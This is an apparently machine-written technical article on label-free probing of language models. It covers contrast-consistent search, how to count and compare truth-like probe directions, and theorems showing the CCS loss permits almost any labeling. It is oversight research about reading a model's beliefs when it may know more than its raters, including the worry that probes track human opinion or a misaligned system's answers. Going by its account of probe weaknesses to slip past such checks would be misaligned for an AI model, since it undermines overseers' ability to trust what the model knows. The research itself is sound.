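# How Many Truth-Like Features Do Label-Free Probes Find? Evidence from Repeated and Orthogonal Searches

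## Contrast pairs, label-free probes and why the number of candidates matters

Label-free probing is a family of methods for reading yes-or-no information out of a language model without using any correct answers. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a probability, such as the probability that the text is true. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels.

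Burns and colleagues were worried about human supervision. A model that learns by imitating people will repeat their misconceptions, and a model that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. Labels are therefore least useful where a model knows more than its overseers. So Burns and colleagues looked for a property that truth has in every subject and that a researcher can check without knowing any answers. They chose negation: the correct answer to a clear-cut question can't be both "yes" and "no". They also expected few other features in a language model to obey the same rule, and most of the method's promise for overseeing very capable models depends on there being few.

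### From one question to two activations

Burns and colleagues use the example "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns this question into a contrast pair by writing "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without recording which version is true. The model processes each text separately, and the researcher keeps the activation at the last token (the last word or piece of a word). This gives two vectors, x+ from the yes text and x- from the no text. Burns and colleagues mostly read the last layer. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a critical follow-up from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) read layer 30 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The endings can also be other words, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. A dataset supplies several hundred such pairs.

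Two differences between x+ and x- matter here. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The large difference in wording can be misleading, because a probe that detects only the last word satisfies the negation rule perfectly. It gives every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, so the two always sum to one, but it answers yes to every question.

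Burns and colleagues remove the effect of the wording by subtracting the mean yes activation from each yes activation and the mean no activation from each no activation. To see why they need two means, suppose that, in a simplified picture, every activation is the sum of a question part, a part for the final word, and a truth part that equals +t for a true text and -t for a false one. If yes and no are the correct answer equally often in the dataset, the truth parts cancel in the average, and the mean yes activation is the average question part plus the "Yes" part. Subtracting this mean removes the "Yes" part and leaves the truth part. A single mean over all activations would contain half the "Yes" part and half the "No" part. Subtracting it would leave half the difference between the two word parts in every vector, with opposite signs in the two members of each pair, and a search for negation-consistent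 features picks up exactly this pattern.

With separate means, both groups of activations centre on zero, so no linear probe can put all the yes texts on one side of its boundary and all the no texts on the other. But real activations aren't such simple sums, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the removal as only partial. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step to the normalization to remove other unwanted features that are salient, meaning they account for much of the variation in the activations. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors but consider that step inessential. From here on, x+ and x- stand for the normalized activations.

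### Scoring a probe without labels

The probe in most of this work is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The points where p(x) equals 0.5 form a flat boundary. The weight vector w stands at right angles to it, and w scaled to length one is the probe's direction. Training adjusts w and b to make the following quantity, averaged over all contrast pairs, as small as possible:

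(p(x+) + p(x-) - 1)² + min(p(x+), p(x-))²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe can make it zero by returning 0.5 for every text, so Burns and colleagues add the confidence loss, the squared minimum, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe that returns 0 for every text makes the confidence loss zero, but neither of these probes makes the sum of the two losses zero.

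Some possible outputs for the cats pair:

| Output | p(x+) | p(x-) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Inconsistent: both texts probably true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

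The last row comes from a short calculation. If the probe returns the same p for every text, the loss is (2p - 1)² + p² = 5p² - 4p + 1, which has a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. A probe can reach this loss with all its weights at zero, when its output doesn't depend on the activation. A trained probe with a loss above 0.2 on new questions does worse than the best constant output by the method's own criterion.

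The best constant is 0.4, rather than 0.5, the natural way to express ignorance, because the confidence loss rewards closeness to 0 but not closeness to 1, which pulls probabilities downwards. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this and took the minimum over four numbers instead: p(x+), p(x-), 1 - p(x+) and 1 - p(x-). Under their version, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good constants, and the lowest loss a constant can reach is still 0.2.

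For a linear probe, the loss also has a geometric interpretation. The two probabilities sum to one exactly when w·x+ + b and w·x- + b are equal and opposite, which means that the midpoint between x+ and x- lies on the probe's boundary. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the weight vector in this case as perpendicular to a plane that separates statements from their negations, with only the vector's length governing the probe's confidence. If every midpoint lies on the boundary and the members of each pair lie on opposite sides of it, however close, doubling w and b lowers the loss without changing the direction. Repeated doubling can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A very low loss on the training pairs therefore shows that the direction separates the members of each pair, but not that it separates them widely or according to truth.

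Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their method requires a direction that separates true inputs from false ones well enough for a probe with access to labels to find it. For such a direction to exist, the model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true and must actually do so as it processes the text. They did not claim to know when those conditions hold.

### From two probabilities to one answer

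A trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, namely p(x+) and 1 - p(x-). They should be equal, but training only pushes them towards each other, so Burns and colleagues take the average:

(p(x+) + 1 - p(x-)) / 2

The answer is yes if the average exceeds 0.5. For the cats question, the good probe in the table gives (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95, so its answer is yes. The inconsistent probe gives (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, so it also answers yes, which is correct. A probe can therefore violate the consistency rule and still score well on accuracy, so the two must be measured separately.

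The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x-). For a linear probe, this happens exactly when w·(x+ - x-) is positive, because the offset b cancels. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of the difference x+ - x- when projected onto the probe's direction.

A probe that is right about everything can have the same loss as one that is wrong about everything. Reversing the signs of w and b changes every probability p to 1 - p, which flips every answer. Pairs that summed to one still do, and the loss on them is unchanged. With the symmetric version from Farquhar and colleagues, the loss is unchanged on all pairs. The rows "confident and right" and "confident and wrong" show this for a single question, and the same holds for a thousand.

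Someone therefore has to supply one bit of information, and in practice it comes from labels. Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both orientations against the test set's correct answers and kept the higher accuracy, a step Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) likewise trains probes without labels, then uses labels to measure their accuracy. One trusted answer would be enough to orient a perfect probe, but if a probe is right only 70 percent of the time, one answer would give the wrong orientation three times in ten, so several would be better.

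Burns and colleagues also describe a way to work out, in principle, which side of the probe means "true" without using labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them should be true. Joining them with "and" must then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false side. This method works only if the model handles such compound statements properly, and the accuracies Burns and colleagues report do not rely on it.

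### The top principal component and the random probe

If an answer is only the sign of a projected difference, CCS is one of several ways to choose the direction to project onto. The same 2022 paper contains a simpler one, the top principal component method (CRC-TPC, for "contrastive representation clustering, top principal component"). It computes x+ - x- for every pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and answers each question by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction. The reasoning is that the two texts in a pair are almost the same except that one is true and the other false, so once normalization has accounted for the wording, the largest remaining variation should be related to truth. Unlike CCS, the method doesn't use probabilities or require them to sum to one. It has the same sign ambiguity as CCS and needs the same extra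 bit to resolve it.

On the language models of 2022, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 70.1 for CRC-TPC, 67.2 for asking the models directly and 83.7 for a probe trained with labels. These figures are now dated, and *Still no lie detector for language models* later found that CCS fails to generalize in very basic ways. The gap of about one point between CCS, which is built on consistency, and CRC-TPC, which does not use it, remains more relevant than the figures themselves.

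Farquhar and colleagues use a random probe as the baseline for such comparisons. They draw its weights at random, set its offset to zero and, without training it, score it like any other probe. They took the idea from Fabien Roger, who had rerun the CCS experiments.

Any probe scores at least 50 percent when the researcher keeps the better of its two readings, and on a test set of 400 questions coin flips would average about 52. Roger's random probes did far better, averaging about 75 percent on some of the easier datasets. A possible explanation is that the differences x+ - x- form two clusters, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for questions whose answer is no. When the clusters are far apart, a plane through the origin at a fairly arbitrary angle can still separate most of one cluster from most of the other. The training objective might therefore contribute little to an accuracy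 of 80 percent.

### Why the count matters

A probe with low loss and high accuracy may track truth, but it may equally track something else that obeys the negation rule, such as what a typical person would say. Someone who thinks that cats are mammals doesn't also think that they are not. Any probe that passes the test is a candidate, and a truth-like feature is any property in the activations that obeys the same rules as truth, whether or not it is truth.

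Collin Burns, the paper's first author, discussed this difficulty in an accompanying essay. He guessed that the models of the time represented only something roughly like "what a human would say is true". He thought a future model with superhuman knowledge would also represent what it believes itself, in a sense he did not define precisely. An overseer would want that second feature, but CCS might find the human-opinion feature instead, and Burns expected this to be a real problem by default.

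Burns's proposed solution depended on several hypotheses. He supposed that the model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, because it represents only features that are useful. For a random question and answer, it may help a model to represent whether the answer is true and whether a person would think so. It would hardly help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentioned him. If there are only a few such features, researchers can enumerate them. Burns suggested finding one feature with low loss, then searching for another that also has low loss but is decorrelated from the first, and so on. He also supposed that one of the features found this way would be the model's own belief.

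Burns thought that even picking the right entry might not need labels. On a question too hard for any person, the human-opinion feature should give roughly 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident yes or no. One objection is that people are often confident when they are wrong. He replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. He expected more difficulty with a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say, and he only sketched a test for that case.

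Burns measured the remaining choice in bits. Singling out one of k candidates takes log2 k bits, because a yes-or-no fact can at best cut the list in half. Suppose there are eight candidates and the overseer knows the answer to a question that splits them evenly. That question rules out four, a second well-chosen one rules out two more and a third leaves one, so the choice takes log2 8 = 3 bits. Burns usually pictured 1 to 3 bits remaining, or two to eight candidates. He thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. An unresolved sign adds one bit, since each direction then stands for two opposite sets of answers.

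The arithmetic explains why he wasn't very concerned about the exact number. In the best case, finding the right candidate among 1,024 instead of eight takes only seven more facts. But a fact on which all the candidates agree eliminates none of them, and if each of eight candidates differs from the others only on one question of its own, finding the right one can take seven facts. Real probes also make mistakes, so an overseer can't discard a candidate for one wrong answer. The number of candidates becomes a serious problem if it grows exponentially. With 2^n candidates, the overseer needs at least n facts. As n approaches the number of questions in the dataset, the overseer has to label nearly the whole dataset by hand, which the method was supposed to avoid.

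Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that truth-like features are few. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Bill Gates's opinion, or at least the opinions of the many groups who write on the internet, may well be worth representing. They also proved that the CCS loss has far more solutions than any such list of features could hold. Burns, too, reasons from which features would be useful to a model, but concludes that few are truth-like, so settling the disagreement requires enumerating them. Roger made the first attempt in 2023, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to the earlier ones rather than decorrelated from them, as Burns had suggested.

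## When two probes count as the same candidate

Before listing candidates, a researcher has to decide when two probes count as the same one. Linear probes on language models have hundreds or thousands of weights, so two training runs rarely end with identical ones. But probes with very different weights can give nearly the same answers, and an overseer chooses between sets of answers. For this reason, Burns has said that he mainly cares how many directions are functionally equivalent. Researchers can also compare probes' directions, their scores, or their behaviour when someone alters the activations, and these comparisons can contradict one another.

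### Two orthogonal probes for one feature

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. True statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones have (-1, -1), with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each coordinate. A horizontal probe classifies a statement as true if the first number is positive, and a vertical probe does the same with the second. Fabien Roger gave a version of this example without noise in the discussion under his post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

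The horizontal probe gets a true statement wrong only if noise lowers the first number by more than 1, or two standard deviations. This happens 2.3 percent of the time, so each probe is 97.7 percent accurate. A probe that adds the two numbers is 99.8 percent accurate. The sum averages 2 for true statements and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, so an error requires the noise to lower the sum by more than 2.83 standard deviations.

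In a real model, the same text gives essentially the same activation every time, so "noise" here means everything else about a statement that shifts a coordinate.

### Comparing directions, scores and answers

The strictest comparison is the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are orthogonal and -1 if they are opposite. Because CCS doesn't determine which side of a probe means "true", a cosine of -1 also indicates the same candidate, with its answers reversed. For contrast pairs, where the offset cancels, identical directions guarantee identical answers. But probes with different directions can also give identical answers, as the horizontal and vertical probes do with a cosine of 0.

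Intermediate cosines are hard to interpret. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.4, which Roger considers quite big, is about thirteen times that, but the directions are still 66 degrees apart. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* reports an average cosine of 0.17 between CCS directions and the top principal component, although the two methods were 71 and 73 percent accurate. The paper leaves comparing the probes' answers to future work, so the low cosine doesn't establish that the methods found different things.

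The cosine also depends on the coordinates, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out. One way to choose them is whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. Whitening the two-coordinate data and adjusting the probes' weights to match leaves every answer unchanged but raises the cosine between the probes from 0 to 0.8.

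This 0.8 is also the correlation between the probes' scores, where a score is the weighted sum w·x. Each coordinate has a variance of 0.25 from noise and 1 from truth. Only the truth part is common to both, so the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. For any two directions u and v, and data with covariance matrix Σ, the formula is:

(u·Σv) / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend Mahalanobis cosine similarity over the ordinary cosine because directions in which the data barely vary can't affect a probe's answers. They tested probes that had been trained with labels on one dataset against a second dataset, where they also trained a reference probe. Mahalanobis similarity to the reference probe explained at least 93 percent of the variation in performance in each of eight combinations of model, layer and subject,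 while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 percent.

The correlation depends on the dataset as well as the probes. If only one statement in ten is true, the correlation between the horizontal and vertical probes falls from 0.8 to 0.59. If every statement is true, only noise varies and the correlation is 0, although the probes agree on as many statements as before. The answers of CCS probes depend only on the differences x+ - x-, so these are the relevant data.

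Comparing yes-or-no answers is closer to what an overseer needs. The horizontal and vertical probes are both right on 95.5 percent of statements and both wrong on 0.05 percent, so they agree on about 95.6 percent. But probes this accurate cannot disagree much. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove that two equally accurate classifiers can disagree at no more than twice their error rate. That limit is about 4.5 percent here, compared with 60 percent for two probes that are 70 percent accurate.

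Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare the observed agreement with what two classifiers would show if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies p1 and p2, the expected agreement is p1p2 + (1 - p1)(1 - p2). They then calculate Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Given their accuracies, the horizontal and vertical probes are expected to agree 95.6 percent of the time. They agree exactly that often, so their kappa is 0. A simpler baseline uses only the fact that each probe answers "true" half the time. The expected agreement is then 50 percent, and kappa is 0.91. The second kappa is high because the probes give nearly the same answers, while the first is 0 because their few errors are unrelated.

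Geirhos and colleagues take a kappa of 0 on errors to imply that two systems use different strategies. The horizontal and vertical probes use different information, but both track truth, so an overseer would count them as one candidate. The error-based kappa is therefore too strict for counting candidates, and it requires labels to measure the probes' accuracies. It is more informative for weak probes. Two probes that are 70 percent accurate and have unrelated errors would agree on 58 percent of questions. If they agree on 90 percent, kappa is 0.76, and they must share many mistakes, perhaps because both track something other than truth.

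*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the error-based kappa can mislead. Kappa is 0 whenever exactly one of the two classifiers is perfect, and it can't be high when their accuracies differ greatly. In the paper's simulations, the 95 percent confidence interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items.

### New inputs, removals and interventions

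Two probes can agree across a broad range of facts and still track different things. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used labels to train probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but the probes performed close to chance when a model changed its answer to match a user's stated belief or was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on the pretended dishonesty did worse than chance on the five ordinary kinds, tending to rank false statements above true ones. But a single probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so disagreement between two probes doesn't show that the model lacks a common feature.

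Another test is to remove one probe's direction from the activations and see whether the other probe still works. Removing the horizontal direction sets the first number to zero in every activation. The vertical probe keeps its 97.7 percent accuracy, so by this test the two probes are different. But removing the diagonal direction, from (-1, -1) to (1, 1), leaves the two groups of statements with the same centre and the same spread, so no probe can do better than chance. The test can give opposite results depending on which direction the researcher removes.

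Alex Mennen, a commenter on Roger's post, suggested removing the direction Σw instead of the probe's own direction w. Any linear probe's score on the remaining data is then uncorrelated with the original probe's score. For the horizontal probe, Σw is (1.25, 1), which is close to the diagonal. Removing it lowers the vertical probe's accuracy to 62 percent. Accuracy stays above 50 percent because uncorrelated scores can still share information. Mennen's stronger guarantee, that no information about the probe's answers remains, requires normally distributed data, so it doesn't apply to data in two clusters.

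Removal experiments on real models have found both duplicates and distinct features. In their study of truthfulness, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all their data and removed its direction. The first five directions were orthogonal, and each was accurate on every kind of truth. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that were accurate on one kind of truth and close to chance on the rest. Orthogonality alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a new direction is a new candidate.

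A researcher can also add a multiple of one probe's direction to the activation while the model runs, and check whether another probe's reading changes. The researcher has to take that reading at a later layer, after the model has computed with the altered activation. Checking at the same layer only repeats the cosine test, since adding a multiple of one direction can't change the reading along an orthogonal one. If changing the activation along either direction leaves the later reading along the other unchanged, researchers call this representational independence.

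But Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, show that the best direction for classifying statements can differ from the best direction for changing the model's computation when the feature of interest correlates with others. In the two-coordinate example, turning a typical false statement into a typical true one means moving from (-1, -1) to (1, 1). The horizontal probe classifies well, but pushing along its direction alone produces (1, -1), which is far from any typical statement. A probe may therefore still track truth even if pushing along its direction has no effect on the model.

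### Noise and structure in disagreements

Now consider two probes that track different features. One perfectly tracks truth, and the other perfectly tracks what most people believe. Most people are right about 956 of 1,000 questions and wrong about the other 44, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of each group. These probes agree on 95.6 percent of the questions, as the horizontal and vertical probes do, and neither version of kappa distinguishes this pair from that one.

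| | Horizontal and vertical probes | Truth and common opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all questions | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Kappa with a 50 percent baseline | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Kappa with a baseline from the accuracies | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on ordinary questions | 95.6% | 100% |
| Agreement on misconceptions | 95.6% | 0% |
| Which probe is right when they disagree | Each about half the time | Always the truth probe |

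The researcher can see the difference only by looking at where the probes disagree. The horizontal and vertical probes disagree on about 4 percent of every kind of question, including about two of the 44 misconceptions. The truth and opinion probes disagree on all 44 misconceptions and nothing else, so one trusted answer to a misconception is enough to choose between them. Where the horizontal and vertical probes disagree, a trusted answer only shows which one happened to be wrong on that question.

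Sorting the questions this way requires knowing which beliefs are misconceptions, and an overseer of a very capable model may not know. Two other checks don't require knowing the answers. The first is how far the scores are from zero when the horizontal and vertical probes disagree. If a model clearly represents both truth and common opinion, both scores should be far from zero, but the wrong probe's score is usually close, at an average distance of 0.19 compared with a typical 1. The second check is to reword each question several times and average the scores. If the noise in each version is independent, averaging over four versions reduces the disagreement between the two probes from 4.4 percent of questions to less than 0.01 percent, while disagreement over misconceptions would remain.

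A more general check is whether disagreements are predictable. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) tests this on image models by training a small network to estimate, from one model's representation, how closely other models match it on which images are similar. For probes, a researcher could train a classifier to predict disagreements from a question's topic and wording. The classifier shouldn't have access to the activations the probes use, because with them even pure noise could look predictable. In the two-coordinate example, the two numbers determine exactly where the probes disagree.

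Sometimes reading the examples is enough to tell two directions apart. Schouten and Bloem studied COPA, a dataset in which a model has to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. The direction that best fitted their version of the consistency requirement found the right answer hardly more often than chance. When they looked at the questions with the strongest readings, they saw that this direction separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The next direction was 70 percent accurate and probably tracked truth. If they hadn't recognized the pattern, they might have mistaken the disagreements between these directions for noise.

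### Counting candidates by grouping probes

The same problem arises in ordinary machine learning, where many models are about equally accurate but give conflicting predictions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues measure it against a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which a single competing model disagrees with the baseline, and ambiguity is the share on which at least one competing model disagrees. On a dataset of criminal defendants, they found that a model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17 percent of people, and that the choice of model affected the predictions for 44 percent.

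*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives ambiguity a practical meaning: if a system declined to answer wherever any competing model disagreed, ambiguity would be the share of cases it declined. The drawback for our purpose is that noise makes ambiguity grow with the number of models. If we extend the two-coordinate example to twenty coordinates, with a probe for each, all twenty probes track the same feature and any two still disagree on only 4.4 percent of statements. But on about 37 percent of statements, at least one of the other nineteen disagrees with the first.

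Counting the models themselves is no more helpful. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that the number of near-optimal models is very large and grows rapidly as the allowed loss of accuracy increases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing them all is generally intractable. It is more useful to sample probes and group those that give similar answers.

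A researcher could run every probe on the same questions and reverse the answers of any probe that disagrees with a chosen reference probe on more than half of them. The researcher could then choose a threshold and group probes only if every pair in the group disagrees on less than that share of questions. Checking every pair keeps a chain of similar probes from linking two very different ones. In a chain of eleven probes where each disagrees with the next on 4 percent of questions, the first and last could disagree on 40 percent.

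Suppose ten probes answer 1,000 questions, including 100 misconceptions. Five track truth and five track common opinion, all with the noise from the two-coordinate example. Two probes for the same feature disagree on about 4.4 percent of questions. A truth probe and an opinion probe disagree on about 13.6 percent, because they nearly always differ on the misconceptions. A disagreement threshold of 2 percent gives ten groups, any threshold from 7 to 11 percent gives two, and a threshold of 16 percent gives one. The wide range that gives two groups is better evidence for two candidates than the result at any single threshold. The twenty orthogonal probes form twenty groups at 2 percent and one at 7 percent, with no similarly wide range that gives an intermediate number.

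The number of groups also depends on the questions. If only 1 percent of the questions were misconceptions, a truth probe and an opinion probe would disagree on about 5.4 percent of them, which is hard to distinguish from 4.4 percent with 1,000 questions. If half were misconceptions, the probes would disagree on 50 percent. To separate two features, a researcher needs plenty of questions on which the features should give different answers.

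Weak probes are much harder to sort. If each of the ten probes matched its own feature on only 70 percent of questions, and their errors were unrelated, two probes for the same feature would disagree on 42 percent of questions. With the original 100 misconceptions, a truth probe and an opinion probe would disagree on 43.6 percent. CCS averaged about 71 percent accuracy on the models of 2022, so this problem could easily arise in practice.

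Finally, the researcher can add more training runs and count the groups again. If the number keeps rising, the search is incomplete. If it levels off, further runs of the same method will probably find few new groups, but a different method might still find more. CCS tends to favour salient features, so a thousand runs could return the same two groups and miss a third, less salient one.

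## How many labelings the consistency objective permits

Grouping probes gives the number of candidates a search has found, but not the number the CCS loss permits, which can be worked out without any training. A labeling is a complete set of yes-or-no answers, one for each question in the dataset. With n questions there are 2^n labelings, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that every one of them has a probe with a perfect loss.

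### Two theorems about the loss

Take any labeling h, where h is 1 for the questions it answers yes and 0 for the others. It may come from the truth, from coin flips or from the alphabetical order of the questions. Define a probe by p(x+) = h and p(x-) = 1 - h. Then, for every question:

- The consistency loss is (h + (1 - h) - 1)² = 0.
- The confidence loss is min(h, 1 - h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0.
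- The averaged answer is (h + 1 - (1 - h)) / 2 = h.

The probe therefore has zero loss and gives exactly the answers in h. For 500 questions there are 2^500 such labelings, or about 3 × 10^150. Counting each labeling and its reverse as one only halves the number.

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so real probes can't reach zero loss, but the other theorem covers probes with any loss. For any probe p and any target labeling g, there is a new probe that gives the answers in g and has the same loss as p. The new probe keeps both of p's probabilities on each question where p already gives the answer in g. On every other question, it replaces p(x+) with 1 - p(x+) and p(x-) with 1 - p(x-).

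This proof needs the symmetric confidence loss. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.8 to the two statements in a pair. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.2. Under the original loss of Burns and colleagues, the total falls from 1.13 to 0.50, because its confidence term rewards only closeness to 0. Under the symmetric version, the total is 0.50 in both cases. So for any probe that tracks truth, every other labeling has a probe with the same loss, and the loss can't rank truth above any of them.

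Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or that the chosen type of probe can express them. The probe in the proof could be a lookup table with a separate entry for each question. A linear probe has only one weight per dimension and an offset, so it may not be able to produce most of the 2^n labelings.

### What a linear probe can express

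On a dataset of typical size, the caveat excludes almost nothing. UnifiedQA, one of the models Roger studied, has activations with 1,024 numbers, and 500 contrast pairs give 1,000 activations. Subtracting each group's mean makes the 500 yes activations sum to zero, and the 500 no activations as well. If these are the only linear relations among the activations, they span 998 of the 1,024 dimensions, and a researcher can choose the 1,000 scores w·x freely as long as each group of 500 sums to zero.

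Suppose a labeling assigns yes to k questions and no to the other 500 - k. We set the offset to zero and give x+ a score of c/k on each question labeled yes and -c/(500 - k) on each question labeled no. We give x- the opposite score on each question. The x+ scores then sum to zero, as required, and so do the x- scores. Because the two scores in each pair are opposite, their probabilities sum to one. As c grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the loss approaches zero.

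The construction fails only for the two labelings that centring rules out, where k is 0 or 500. A linear probe can therefore fit any of the other 2^500 - 2 labelings with arbitrarily low training loss.

The same reasoning works for up to 513 pairs in 1,024 dimensions, and for up to 2,049 pairs in the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J, Roger's other model. With more data, the probe starts to run out of room. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, gives the rate. Take N vectors in d dimensions, any d of which are linearly independent. The number of ways a flat boundary through the origin can divide them into two sides is:

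2 × [C(N-1, 0) + C(N-1, 1) + ... + C(N-1, d-1)]

Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For example, with four arrows in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labelings. As a line through the origin rotates full circle, it crosses one arrow at a time, eight times in all, and each crossing produces a new labeling.

A CCS probe's answers depend only on the sign of w·(x+ - x-), so the vectors to count are the differences, one per question. In 1,024 dimensions:

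| Questions | Labelings a linear probe can produce | Bits needed to pick one, per question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2^500 - 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,025 | 2^1,025 - 2 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 2^2,047 (half of all labelings) | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | about 2^3,320 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | about 2^4,760 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | about 2^8,230 | 0.08 |

The share of labelings a linear probe can produce falls sharply once there are more than twice as many questions as dimensions, although the number of such labelings keeps growing. With 100,000 questions, an overseer relying only on the loss and the probe's linear form would still need at least about 8,200 trusted facts. These figures are upper limits because a low loss also requires the two members of each pair to lie on opposite sides of the boundary, which not every labeling in the table allows.

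The calculation also assumes that activations are usefully independent, but in practice they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a labeling depends on a direction in which the data vary a thousandth as much as usual, the probe needs weights about a thousand times larger to read it. An ordinary training run may never reach weights that large, even though such a probe exists.

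### Training loss and test loss

If a probe can fit almost any labeling of its training questions, a low training loss is no evidence that it has found something truth-like. Roger's measurements in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* are what we would expect in that case. The 2022 paper illustrated CCS with a histogram of confident, consistent predictions, but these turned out to be predictions on the training set. Roger found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that returns 0.4 for every text.

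The probes were overconfident on many test questions, rating both the yes text and the no text as true, or both as false. Under the original loss, a pair with both probabilities near 1 has a loss of about 2, and a pair with both near 0 has a loss of about 1. If the two errors are equally common and the probe is perfect on every other pair, confident contradictions on 13 percent of the pairs are enough to raise the average loss to 0.2.

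Accuracy fell much less. Roger found that probes usually assigned a higher probability to the right member of a pair than to the wrong one, so the averaged answer was often correct even when the two probabilities were inconsistent. He concluded that CCS works by locating a useful region of the activations rather than by finding directions that satisfy the rules of truth.

He trained his probes with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step to reduce overfitting. Removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. He recommended more data or stronger regularization for finding features that are actually truth-like.

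Burns didn't find the distinction between training and test questions very important. He regards CCS as a way of clustering examples, and since it needs no labels, an overseer can always add the hard questions to the training data. That is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but it doesn't make training loss a useful check. With 500 pairs in 1,024 dimensions, the probe can reach a low loss on any question added to the training set, whichever answer it gives. On held-out questions, it has to separate pairs it never fitted, and it can do that reliably only if its direction reflects some regularity in how the model represents statements. Test loss is therefore the better measure of whether a probe is a candidate, and some of the accurate probes of 2022 may have failed by that measure.

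### Exponentially many directions from independent facts

Fitting noise is one way to get a huge number of labelings. Responding to Burns's guess that truth-like features are few, Roger described another way that involves no noise and doesn't go away with more data about the same facts.

Suppose a model stores d facts and gives each its own coordinate. A statement of fact 3 has a 1 in the third coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and its negation has a -1 there instead. Any direction whose weights are all 1 or -1 gives each statement a score of 1 or -1 and gives its negation the opposite score. There are 2^d such directions, and each has a CCS loss near zero once its weights are scaled up.

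With three facts, there are eight such directions. If the three coordinates stand for "cats are mammals", "Paris is in France" and "seven is prime", the direction (1, 1, 1) labels all three correctly. The direction (1, 1, -1) labels the first two correctly and the third incorrectly, with equal confidence. Rewording or repeating the statements doesn't distinguish these directions, because each coordinate stays the same. With d facts, at most d of the 2^d directions can be mutually orthogonal, so a search that requires orthogonality would miss the rest.

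Roger expected models to store groups of facts rather than use one coordinate per fact. A group might contain facts that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, or facts that depend on whether climate change is real. If a model learns late in training that truth is useful for prediction, it can select the right combination of existing groups instead of building a new circuit. With a few hundred groups, there would be 2 to the power of a few hundred combinations, each of which obeys the negation rule. He also expected far more approximate solutions than exact ones.

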